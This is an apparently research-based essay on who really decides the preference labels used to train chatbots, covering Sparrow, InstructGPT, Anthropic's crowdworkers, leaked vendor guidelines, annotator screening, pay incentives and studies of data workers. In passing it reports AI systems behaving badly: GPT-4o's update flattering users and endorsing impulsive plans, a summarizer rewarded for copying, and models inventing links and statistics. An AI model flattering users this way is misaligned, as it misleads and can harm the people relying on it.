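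Sparrow's developers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of label and used them together. This changed who made the trade-offs. InstructGPT's annotators had to decide whether a big gain in helpfulness was worth a small loss of harmlessness. Sparrow's annotators could choose the best reply in one task and, in another, report that the chatbot had broken a rule. The developers, who built the training system, then decided how much a breach should count against a good reply.

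The rules didn't come from the annotators either. The researchers drew on published lists of harms that language models can cause and consulted an in-house lawyer about legal, financial and medical advice. They wrote some rules because annotators might not object on their own, for example to a chatbot claiming to have a body. A rater who enjoyed chatting to a program with opinions and feelings would also have had to mark its claims to have them as a breach. Their label would accurately describe what the chatbot did without showing what they liked.

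Annotators still have some discretion when they answer narrow questions. Sparrow's annotators went through an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks, but still sometimes disagreed about whether it had broken a rule. Glaese and colleagues write that some requirements of good behavior are ambiguous, and that annotators often lack the knowledge to tell whether a source supports a statement. An annotator also has to interpret what counts as "financial advice", but isn't asked whether chatbots should give it.

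### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's 2022 project is the main counterexample to the idea that annotators just carry out the employer's instructions. The company thought human feedback was most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. It largely let its annotators, called crowdworkers, decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It hoped that, for the same money, varied labels from a crowd would be as valuable as a smaller set it had checked more carefully.

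Most of the labels came from US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification. Roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic kept those in this group who held sophisticated and varied conversations with the model. It later recruited others through Upwork and vetted them in a similar way. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also be better judges of the model's replies, and their writing was easier to check than their labels.

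Anthropic had considered the usual method, in which a company sets the correct answers to some items and checks whether annotators match them. This would have worked badly for open-ended conversations because no two annotators had the same one. Anthropic also tried having annotators review each other's choices. People who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart. If Anthropic had selected annotators for agreement, it might have lost some of its most interesting ones.

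The 63% agreement rate comes from about 320 comparisons that the researchers later labeled themselves. That rate is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, but it isn't strong evidence that the annotators had a different standard. The researchers suspected that these comparisons were unusually hard. Also, the predictions of their largest reward model, which they had fine-tuned on annotators' choices, matched the researchers' labels slightly more often than the annotators' own labels did. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from inconsistency or carelessness, which tthe model could average out by training on many people's choices, although it had also been through an earlier stage of preference training.

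The annotators' freedom also had limits. Anthropic's detailed instructions for the helpfulness task asked them to use their overall judgment and compared a good assistant to a helpful friend or an expert, but also included worked examples with verdicts. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat. A reply that mentions the assistant's son and his experience with animals is misleading, since a chatbot has no son. Another reply cites an invented statistic, and annotators were told to be suspicious of any such claim. The assistant was also supposed to be polite, friendly and suitably humble, and to turn down highly inappropriate requests. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular annotators further suggestions on Slack, including that they treat confident inaccuracy as a kind of harm.

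Annotators didn't always do as Anthropic wished. The instructions warned them that the model had no internet access and often made up web addresses, yet they often preferred replies with links that didn't work. They probably liked replies that seemed to have a source and didn't click on the links, so their choices are hardly evidence that people like broken links. A label that departs from the employer's wishes doesn't necessarily express a view the annotator would defend.

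About 44,000 of the project's 162,000 or so comparisons came from another task, in which annotators tried to make the model behave badly and chose the *more harmful* of two replies. In training, Anthropic treated the other reply as the better one. The annotators' judgment counted, because they used their own sense of what was harmful. But they picked the reply that the company, and probably most of them, thought worse. Their choice can be called a preference for the other reply only as a description of how the data was used.

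That task also shows how a developer can influence a model without writing any rules about good answers. Because annotators kept choosing the more harmful reply, the conversations became steadily worse, which made it easier to fully trick the model. The researchers came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Some of their earlier models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, though nothing suggests that the annotators wanted this. The researchers blamed too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

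### Votes from ordinary users

Users have even more freedom than Anthropic's annotators did. Someone who gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up usually asked the question and knows what they wanted. No one pays them for the vote or tells them what a good answer is. Among large collections of labels, these votes seem a strong candidate to be called human preferences in the everyday sense.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In an explanation published in May, the company concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings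 can favor more agreeable answers.

OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its diagnosis as early, so the ratings may explain only part of the problem. Users in a small trial before the release had also reacted well to the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company sided with the users, which it later called a mistake.

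A thumbs-up may mean only that someone enjoyed an answer. The same person might think less of it after acting on the advice, or after learning that the chatbot praises everybody. Sycophancy can do serious harm. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that several lawsuits allege GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to users' suicides. OpenAI therefore had good reason to withdraw the update, but in doing so it put its own standard above users' votes. A developer that does this may end up with a better chatbot, but it can't also claim that the chatbot's behavior is simply what its users prefer.

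### Commercial guidelines that became public

The guidelines behind today's commercial chatbots are usually confidential. Journalists have seen some of them since 2025, after somebody leaked them or a vendor left them on the open web.

Cox obtained leaked material from Project Lily, including instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system. OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors for the project to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques possible responses. According to one guide, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human-like.

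"Appropriately" leaves a lot open. A reviewer who likes a chatty tone and one who finds it cloying could both follow that sentence and choose different responses. They would agree more often if the rest of the guide has worked examples of too much warmth, as Anthropic's 2022 instructions did for dishonesty, but Cox quotes only short passages. The reviewers do sometimes know more about the user than InstructGPT's annotators did. Above the prompt there may be a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for before, and occasionally of where they live. That should help a reviewer guess what the user wanted, but it is still a guess at a stranger's wishes. (Some of the prompts ask ChatGPT to keep their contents to itself, so those users presumably had no idea that anyone else would judge the reply.)

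A much more detailed set of rules came from Surge AI, a vendor whose clients include Google and OpenAI. Blum (2025), in *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*, describes an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance", which anybody with the link could open in Google Docs. Surge took it down after the magazine *Inc.* contacted the company. Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research, but it was last updated in July 2024, a year before the story, and is addressed to the workers who label chatbot responses. Blum doesn't connect it to a particular chatbot.

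Many of its rules turn on small differences in wording:

| Request | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| "how do I break into an office building?" | Refuse |
| "how do people break into office buildings?" | Explain in general terms |
| An essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda | Refuse |
| A good joke about gay people | Tell one that isn't insulting |
| Instructions for making a 3D gun | Refuse |
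| How manufacturers make guns | Answer |
| Any request for medical advice | Decline and refer the user to a professional |

Even a worker who thinks the two questions about office buildings are equally dangerous, or equally harmless, should label them as the document instructs. A nurse who can see that an answer about a common painkiller is correct and useful would still have to mark it as a violation if it counts as medical advice. Workers should also mark claims that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety", even if they are very worried that it will.

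Detailed rules still need interpreting. Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labor whom Blum interviewed, sees a "very murky, gray zone" in which workers must judge whether a user is curious or dangerous. Futurism points out that a ban on encouraging anything illegal is vague, because laws differ between countries. Workers in Manila and Nairobi could apply the ban in good faith and reach different answers.

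Most of the changes in the new version let chatbots say more than before. Surge told workers that if they marked a response as unsafe but personally thought it was fine, they might be misreading the rules or "overthinking it". Workers could therefore use their own opinions to catch mistakes in applying the rules, but not to override them. In the passage Blum quotes, Surge gave no similar advice to workers who thought a permitted answer was dangerous.

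Developers also publish documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), whose stated aims include transparency and public discussion, describes the behavior the company is aiming for, and the April 2025 version acknowledges that OpenAI's production models didn't yet fully reflect it. The leaks are still important because an outsider can compare a published standard with a leaked annotation guide, but can't assume that annotators worked from the same text.

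The developer may not have written the annotators' instructions, either. Another of Surge's files, a spreadsheet, listed websites for workers to use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were acceptable sources, while *The New York Times* and Reddit were not. The file was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Anthropic said that it hadn't known about the list and that the vendor had made it without Anthropic's involvement, as quoted in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. Surge declined to comment on that point.

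*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports a similar problem at Scale AI in June 2025. The company had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs, some of which outsiders could edit. Leaks like these can show what instructions annotators were working from, but establishing who decided on those instructions takes more evidence. If Anthropic's account is right, a worker who rejected a source because it was on Surge's list was following the judgment of their employer, not of Anthropic, whose model they were training.

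## Selecting, training and auditing the annotators

A developer can also influence the labels without changing the guidelines, by choosing who applies them, correcting those people's choices, and no longer giving work to anyone who keeps choosing differently. In 2020, OpenAI made agreement with its researchers a condition of the job, after annotators on a previous project rewarded summaries that the researchers thought poor. Anthropic decided against selecting its 2022 annotators for agreement.

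### How the 2019 annotators came to reward copying

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizer whose summaries annotators preferred to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers found these numbers worrying. Their model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, and the annotators slightly preferred the even cruder method of taking the first three sentences of the text.

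The researchers concluded that the annotators had been judging a different kind of quality from the one the model was meant to learn, perhaps because checking for copying is quick. They blamed their own quality control, which had "failed to detect and penalize this behavior".

Scale AI, the vendor, checked its freelancers using gold items, which are test questions with answers fixed in advance. To create them, a few trusted annotators learned the task from the written instructions and some examples that the researchers had labeled, then labeled a large number of items. Scale kept the items on which several annotators agreed, mixed them into the freelancers' ordinary work, and filtered out people who did badly on them.

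Scale already checked whether the freelancers' labels agreed with other people's, mostly those of its own trusted annotators and only sometimes those of the researchers. If the trusted annotators also treated copying as a sign of accuracy, checks against their labels would have rewarded freelancers for doing the same.

Another weakness of the gold items was that they all came from the model as it was before training. As the model changed, its new outputs looked less and less like the gold items, so a freelancer could in principle have learned to tell which items were tests. Labels also went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so by the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

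It is unclear how much the annotators and the researchers disagreed. The paper's main text puts their agreement on Reddit summaries at 46%, but an appendix gives 46% as the annotators' agreement with one another and 38% as their agreement with the researchers. If the appendix is right, the annotators may have shared a standard that the researchers didn't. But the margins of error are wide, and in the appendix's figures for another task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, the annotators agreed more with the researchers than with one another.

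### Making agreement a condition of the job

For the next summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues used their own choices as the standard. They first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few people to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through Upwork and the labeling services Scale and Lionbridge.

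New recruits went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some of the comparisons, trainees immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept trainees who met minimum standards for both speed and agreement with the researchers' choices.

The checks continued after the real work started. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators and show them where they differed. The researchers also labeled some items themselves and fired the weakest annotators. They answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes went over disagreements in one-to-one video calls.

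They also watched for drift, a gradual change in the standard that annotators applied. Most batches included some comparisons between human-written summaries and those of an early model. A change in how often annotators chose the human-written summaries would probably have meant that their standard had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

The instructions for comparisons listed six qualities, in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness and matching its style. They set no firm rules for trading one quality off against another, which annotators were to learn "through practice and feedback on our website". Annotators therefore had less freedom in practice than the written guidelines suggest, because they had already seen how the researchers weighed qualities such as clarity and accuracy, and had kept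 the job by weighing them in much the same way.

For a separate task, in which annotators scored single summaries from 1 to 7, the researchers wrote a rubric:

| Quality | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Impossible to understand | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to understand | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | Completely wrong or made up | At least one substantial claim that the post doesn't support | Nothing incorrect or misleading |
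| Coverage | Nothing relevant to the post | Lacks at least one important piece of information | Has all the important information |
| Overall quality | Terrible | Okay, but with a lot of room for improvement | Excellent |

Any detail that wasn't in the post, however small, capped the accuracy score at 5, so annotators who spotted one had little choice about how to score accuracy. They had much more choice in scoring overall quality, because they could consider anything else they felt was important.

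Even after training, annotators could still split almost evenly over which of two summaries was better. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A mentions both problems but wrongly has her doubting whether to try on dresses at all. Summary B is accurate but covers only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't typical.

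The researchers sometimes deferred to the annotators. When the project moved to news articles, annotators gave the first three sentences of an article a higher average score than the human-written summary. A similar result had looked like a failure in 2019. The researchers reviewed 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the annotators had favored the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. The researchers decided the annotators' explanations made sense.

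This casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis. The 2019 annotators may have had good reasons for preferring copied sentences to human-written summaries of news articles, even if they also took shortcuts. The diagnosis is more plausible for Reddit posts, where simple copying did badly with the 2020 annotators.

### What the agreement rates measure

Stiennon and colleagues report several agreement rates. Guessing would give 50% in each case, because annotators chose between two summaries.

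| Who | Which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher | Two summaries from the same early model | 77% |
| Two researchers | Two summaries from the same early model | 73% |
| Annotator and researcher | Training data as a whole (estimate) | 73% |
| Two annotators | Training data as a whole | 72% |
| Majority of three annotators and researcher | Training items with enough labels | 77% |
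| Two researchers | The hardest comparisons | About 65% |
| Two researchers | The easiest comparisons | About 80% |
| Two researchers | Comparisons they had discussed | About 95% |

The first two rows suggest that a trained annotator could stand in for a researcher about as well as another researcher could, which is what Coyne's extension role requires. Annotators agreed with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with one another, but the margins of error are 2 and 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

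Agreement depends heavily on how difficult the comparisons are. The same researchers, with the same opinions, agreed 65% of the time on one kind of comparison and 80% on another, so an agreement rate means little unless we know how hard the items were. The 95% figure also suggests how much agreement people can reach just by talking. Annotators could talk to the researchers in a chat room and on video calls, so some of their agreement may have come from persuasion or compliance rather than similar tastes.

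Combining three annotators' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This suggests that many disagreements with the researchers were individual slips or quirks, which a majority vote tends to cancel out. If the annotators had shared their own standard, adding more of them should have made the verdict differ more consistently from the researchers'.

The improvement was also smaller than it would have been if all the departures were random and independent. If each annotator had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every item, regardless of what the others did, a majority of three would match them 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The shortfall could mean that annotators shared some views the researchers didn't, but it would also occur if some comparisons were nearly even choices for everyone, as the researchers' disagreements with one another suggest. Most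 of the training data had only one label per comparison, so other annotators' labels could not offset one person's quirks.

### Screening people for sensitive topics

Choosing between summaries of Reddit posts rarely touches on politics or morality. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge answers to almost any request, and OpenAI wanted people who could recognize harmful content and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Ouyang and colleagues describe a screening test with four criteria:

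- The candidate flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured agreement with their own flags. "Sensitive" covered anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political content.
- The candidate ranked several answers to a customer's request, and the researchers compared the ranking with theirs.
- The candidate wrote answers to sensitive requests that called for some nuance, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 7.
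- The candidate named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and an average writing score of 6. These were soft cutoffs, and the researchers made the final selection subjectively from anonymized results.

With the last criterion, OpenAI tried to get a wider range of perspectives. It couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked applicants what they knew about instead. But the other three criteria depended on the researchers' judgment, so the test favored people who were sensitive to the same things as the researchers. Someone who knew from experience that a phrase was insulting to their community could lose points for flagging it if the researchers had missed the insult.

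Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. But they wrote that researchers' labels are probably not the right gold standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they recommended involving people from the affected groups, both in defining good behavior and as annotators.

### Gold items and layers of review

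Six research institutions built PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, with government funding. The project began collecting its preference data in September 2024. About 40% of the annotators were researchers and specialists from the project, and the rest came through a contractor, KODA.AI (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, *PLLuM*, 2025).

Outside applicants had to rate chatbot answers, correct flawed ones, write better answers where necessary and explain low ratings. The project received 70 applications and selected people for their consistency with its gold-standard ratings, the clarity of their explanations and their knowledge of the subject. All the annotators then worked through 100 gold items. They received individual reports on their mistakes and attended group debriefings, and only those who agreed closely enough with the experts could start on the real data.

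Senior reviewers, whom the project called super-annotators, then spot-checked each batch. An unexplained rating could lead to feedback or a request for clarification. Annotators were supposed to mark ties only in exceptional cases, and they could skip at most 40% of ranking tasks and 5% of rating tasks, so someone with no real preference would sometimes have had to pick an answer anyway.

If annotators treated similar requests differently, reviewers were also supposed to consider whether the guidelines had a gap. When none of the four answers in a ranking task was good enough, the annotator could write a fifth, which the project automatically ranked first. The five answers could then produce ten preference comparisons. Even if a reviewer had approved the result, the annotator had written the winning answer in four of them.

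The project was most selective in choosing annotators for contested subjects. It sent controversial, toxic and adversarial requests only to annotators affiliated with NASK, one of the six institutions, who had extra training in ethics and safety. Outside annotators got neutral requests, such as writing tasks and factual questions. Kocoń and colleagues give good reasons for this, including sparing outside workers from distressing material. But the labels on questions of Polish history and politics, where opinions presumably vary most, therefore came from people who worked for the developer.

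In most of these checks, the employer looks for the annotator's mistakes. Annotators on PLLuM could also refer a difficult request to an ethics coordinator. A similar option might have helped the 2019 project, where a bug in the code once reversed the reward. Because the instructions told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving annotators an equivalent of the cord that lets Toyota's workers stop the production line.

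### What a cutoff removes

A test can exclude candidates because of their opinions. Suppose a developer gives two candidates 100 gold items. Twenty of them depend on a contested rule, such as that a chatbot should never joke about religion, and the answer key follows that rule. Both candidates work equally carefully, and each matches the key on 68 of the other 80 items. The one who accepts the rule also matches it on 17 of the contested items and scores 85%. The dissenter, who thinks that gentle jokes are fine, matches it on only 2 and scores 70%. A cutoff of 75% would remove only the dissenter.

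Suppose that a third of careful candidates share the dissenter's view. Without a cutoff, the candidates' labels on the contested items would match the key about 60% of the time, and with one, 85%. Someone who saw only the finished dataset might conclude that people largely agree about religious jokes.

Removing the dissenter makes sense if the annotators' role is extension, but not if the developer wants to know what people think of the jokes. The dissenter could also stay by learning the expected answer from the key and the reasons for it, and then passing with 85%. The annotators would then hold the same range of opinions as before, but their labels would no longer show that range.

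The effect depends on which items are in the test. Several trusted annotators had agreed on each of Scale's 2019 gold items, so those items probably included few contested cases. A dissenter could do well on such a test just by paying attention. A test built from the developer's rulings on difficult cases is much more likely to exclude people for their views.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe the problem with a simple model. They call checks by an expert the workhorse of quality control in the industry, and assume that an annotator either considers an item carefully or picks an answer at random. The chance that the annotator matches the expert is then:

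P(match) = (1 + c × η) / 2

Here η is the share of items that the annotator considers carefully, and c measures how closely the annotator's preferences match the expert's. On those items, the annotator always agrees with the expert if c is 1, and agrees only half the time if c is 0.

In the invented example, both candidates were careful throughout, so η is 1 for both. The candidate who accepted the rule has a c of 0.7, which gives a score of 85%, and the dissenter has a c of 0.4, which gives 70%. But someone who accepted the rule and guessed on 43% of the items would also score 70%, so the score alone isn't enough to tell whether a candidate disagreed with the rule or was careless.

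Checking is also expensive. Liu and colleagues estimated how many items an expert would have to inspect to tell a committed annotator from one who guesses too often. On three of four preference datasets, the estimate was between 100 and 500 items per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions, because many comparisons were close calls. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week and the company checks quality weekly, the expert might have to redo a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this might as well have the experts do the labeling.

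One proposal is to give annotators some items twice and check whether they choose the same answer. Because this doesn't compare anyone's opinion with an expert's, a careful annotator who disagrees with the expert should pass. It would not have caught the 2019 problem, because an annotator who always picks the copied summary is consistent. It also assumes that careful people rarely change their minds, but the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often did.

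### What pay adds

Annotators who pass the screening test can still disagree with a reviewer, and the way they are paid may give them a reason to hide the disagreement. In another invented example, a vendor pays $0.30 for each label a reviewer accepts and nothing for the rest. An annotator prefers answer B but thinks there is a 70% chance the reviewer will choose A.

The annotator earns $0.21 on average by submitting A (0.7 × $0.30) and $0.09 by submitting B (0.3 × $0.30), so giving the honest answer, B, costs $0.12 in expected pay. That is a small amount for one label, but it is more than half of what the annotator could expect to earn from the item, and it would add up to $12 over 100 similar items.

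The expected cost of honesty depends on how well the annotator can predict the reviewer's choice. If A and B seem equally likely to be accepted, honesty costs nothing. If the annotator prefers B but is 90% sure that the reviewer will choose A, choosing B costs an expected 24 cents. Training that shows annotators the researchers' choices and reasons helps them predict the reviewer, so it also raises this cost. The vendor can lower it by reviewing fewer labels. If it checks one label in ten and pays for the others automatically, the expected loss in the original example falls to 1.2 cents. But a rejection may cost the annotator more than the payment for one label if it also counts towards a score that determines whether they get more work.

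Liu and colleagues compare two other ways of tying pay to checks. Under a bonus scheme, annotators get a base payment, plus a fixed bonus if they pass an assessment. Under a linear scheme, pay rises steadily with the share of checked items that they pass. The company can't directly observe how carefully annotators work, so it does worse under either scheme than it would if it could.

As the number of checked items, n, grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Checking four times as many items would cut it to a quarter with linear pay and to slightly less than half with a bonus. A bonus is less efficient because extra care improves the chance of earning it most for annotators near the pass mark. Annotators comfortably above the mark gain almost nothing by trying harder, whereas linear pay always rewards a little more care.

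These results come from a mathematical model, so they don't show how vendors actually pay. In the model, annotators choose only how carefully to work, so it doesn't cover an annotator who considers an item carefully, prefers B and submits A.

Even with that assumption, dissenters earn less for taking care when pay depends on matching an expert. With the values of c from the earlier example, going from pure guessing to full care raises the match rate from 50% to 85% for someone who accepts the contested rule, but only to 70% for a dissenter. Under linear pay, the dissenter would gain a little over half as much from the same extra care. They could make up the difference by working out what the expert wants.

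Stiennon and colleagues paid their annotators by the hour, so the annotators didn't lose pay for any single honest answer. But they still had to agree with the researchers often enough to keep the job, so they had a similar reason to predict the researchers' choices. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of influence, writing that their labelers' preferences depended partly on the instructions, on who had given them, and on receiving them as part of a paid job.

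### How much the screening changed

The developer selected annotators who agreed with it, but the evidence does not establish that this is why their labels agree with the developer. Annotators and researchers might have agreed anyway, because they had similar tastes or because the items were easy.

Stiennon and colleagues tried removing the labels of annotators who agreed with the researchers less often, but this didn't make the reward model more accurate. Labels that annotators had little confidence in were less useful, but it was still better to keep them. Accidental errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, and discarding labels leaves the reward model with less training data. However, this result covers only annotators who had passed the initial threshold and hadn't been fired, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the researchers had kept everyone.

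InstructGPT provides a better test, because OpenAI hired a separate group of annotators from the same vendors without screening them or using them to produce training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened annotators, and agreed with one another slightly more often, in 77.3% of comparisons compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Screening evidently wasn't necessary to get annotators who agreed with one another or who liked the model.

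Ouyang and colleagues also divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other annotators, though the small gap suggests that some of it was particular to the people who had supplied the labels. The experiment provides little evidence about screening because it didn't compare screened annotators with unscreened ones.

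The unscreened group's results also don't rule out an effect of screening. Most of InstructGPT's outputs were so much better than GPT-3's that people with quite different standards could have agreed on which model was better. The two groups may also have disagreed about the sensitive content that the screening test covered, but only about 7% of the requests in the training comparisons involved such content. Even if screening had changed 20% of the labels on those requests, it would have changed only about 1.4% of all labels, which would hardly show up in an average.

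A developer could check how much its screening test affects the labels by asking some of the candidates who failed to label the same sensitive items as those who passed. If the two groups mostly chose the same answers, the screening would have made little difference. If they disagreed about particular rules, the developer would know which opinions its cutoff had removed.

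## Examining the employment behind the labels

Annotators may also give a developer the answers it wants because they think the decision belongs to whoever pays for the labels. Researchers who study how people collect, sort and label data for AI have found this attitude in several countries. They have mostly studied people who label images, so their findings may only partly apply to annotators who compare chatbot answers.

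### The client's right to decide what an image shows

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two companies that label images for clients. One, in Buenos Aires, employed around 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighborhoods. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers watched the work for several weeks and drew on 24 interviews. They also spoke to managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and to staff at a Berlin company that uses labeled images.

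In one project, a client asked the Sofia team to label every face in a set of photos with a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities. An interviewer asked how anyone could tell whether a woman in a photo was over 65. Ali, the project manager, zoomed in on the area around her eyes and replied that everything was clear. None of the annotators had asked him a question about the project. When annotators were unsure about a label, the company asked the client, whose interpretation the founder described as "usually the one that makes sense".

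Miceli and colleagues found that annotators rarely noticed the client's influence. They mostly considered the labels obvious and assumed that clients and managers knew better. Even people who disagreed with a classification tended to accept that "the one who is paying" had the right to decide. The researchers borrow the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "symbolic power" for this authority to impose a classification that people accept as natural.

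Whose judgment a label records depends on which of these two attitudes the annotator has. An annotator who finds a label obvious is giving a sincere opinion, even though somebody else chose the categories, while one who defers to the client replaces their own opinion with the client's, or with a guess at it.

The Buenos Aires team did the second of these on a project with hardly any instructions. A large local company wanted a count of the vehicles driving into a gas station, by type, and let the team choose the types. They settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, but then had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Several worried about not knowing what the client expected. Nati, a quality analyst, said they were trying to guess "what the client would value the most".

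This seems to conflict with the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, who inferred that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views. The terms of employment may explain the difference. The annotators in that experiment did a single job for researchers at a good hourly rate, while the Buenos Aires team was competing with other annotation companies for a contract with an important client. When guidelines leave a gap, annotators may use their own judgment only if they have little to gain from guessing how the client would judge.

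The two companies may not be typical. The researchers chose companies with traditional hierarchies and vulnerable workers partly because they expected power to be easier to observe there. Many annotators in Sofia also spoke limited English, the language of their interviews, so some who called the work easy may have had doubts they couldn't readily express.

### Who designs the work and who carries it out

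The political economist Harry Braverman described a more general version of this arrangement in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that modern management separates the design of work from its execution. A machinist might once have decided how to cut a metal part, but now an office plans each step and the machinist follows the plan. This gives managers more control over the result and makes the machinist easier to replace.

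Some annotation projects fit this description closely. The developer decides what counts as a good answer, and annotators apply that decision to one item after another, often without knowing what the labels are for. But no developer can fully write down what makes an answer good, so annotators have to use some judgment. Braverman's critics have pointed out that employers sometimes give workers a lot of freedom because it produces better results, and Anthropic's 2022 project looks like an example.

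In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied how data work is designed and carried out. ("Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for the network of texts, practices and objects through which power operates.) They collected 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people from companies that order data. The workers were on three online platforms in Venezuela or at an Argentine company the researchers call Alamo. Judging by the interviewees, Alamo is the Buenos Aires company from the 2020 study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

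Most of the tasks involved sorting or labeling images and text, but some were close to preference comparisons. In one, workers chose the better of two lists of up to eight search suggestions. The instructions for another task told workers, "We value your individual opinion and review each result", but also warned that those who gave low-quality responses would be "banned and not paid". Workers who wanted to give their own opinion would first have had to consider what the reviewer might think of it. Miceli and Posada interpret such warnings to mean that an accurate response is one that matches what the client believes.

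Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts on one of the platforms, thought the client wouldn't count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. If he had labeled it according to his own reading, the client could have marked his work as wrong.

The platforms checked answers automatically, using gold items and repeated questions. They also compared workers' answers and treated the most common one as correct. Workers responded by writing guides for each other in Spanish, which translated the instructions, explained the categories and advised on how to avoid a ban. The guides greatly helped people who struggled with the English originals. But if 20 workers choose the same answer, they may all have read the same guide, and the agreement rate would be the same if they had reached that answer independently.

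Workers had little opportunity to question the instructions. None of the platforms let them suggest changes to the labels. One, which the researchers call Clickrating, had space for comments on the outputs. Juan, who worked on another platform, lost his account and the money in it without an explanation. He told the researchers that asking questions in the platform's chat channel could lead to a ban. Alamo's workers could ask their managers, but their concerns rarely reached the client. Alamo's managers and team leaders had more influence, and wrote some instructions with its largest client.

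Miceli and Posada found the platform workers through Facebook and Discord groups and through other participants. Members of these groups are probably more likely than other workers to use shared guides, so the guides may be less common than the interviews suggest.

### From labeling images to comparing answers

Much of this could apply to preference comparisons. A person ranking chatbot answers may also depend on a client they never meet, know little about the product and risk losing work if a reviewer disagrees. If the guidelines don't specify whether a short answer is better than a thorough one, the annotator has as much reason as the team counting vehicles did to guess what the client wants.

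Comparing responses also differs from labeling images in important ways. Someone labeling an image usually has to choose from the client's list of categories, so the client's view of the subject is built into the software, whereas someone comparing two poems can choose either for any reason. A reviewer can easily show that an annotator labeled a police car as an ordinary car, but showing that an annotator chose the wrong poem is much harder. Annotators comparing responses also have less reason to assume that the client knows best. A company that builds software for insurers knows which kinds of car damage matter to it, but a nurse may be a better judge than the developer of whether an answer about medication is safe.

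For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen annotators, including some who compared chatbot answers. One of them, whom he calls Anna, worked from Texas on DeepMind's Sparrow for about $14 an hour plus bonuses. She talked to the chatbot all day and chose the better of two responses each time. She was supposed to consider accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and to check whether Sparrow had broken rules such as the one against giving medical advice. Even if both responses were badly wrong, she had to choose one and explain why. If they were bad enough, she could write a better one.

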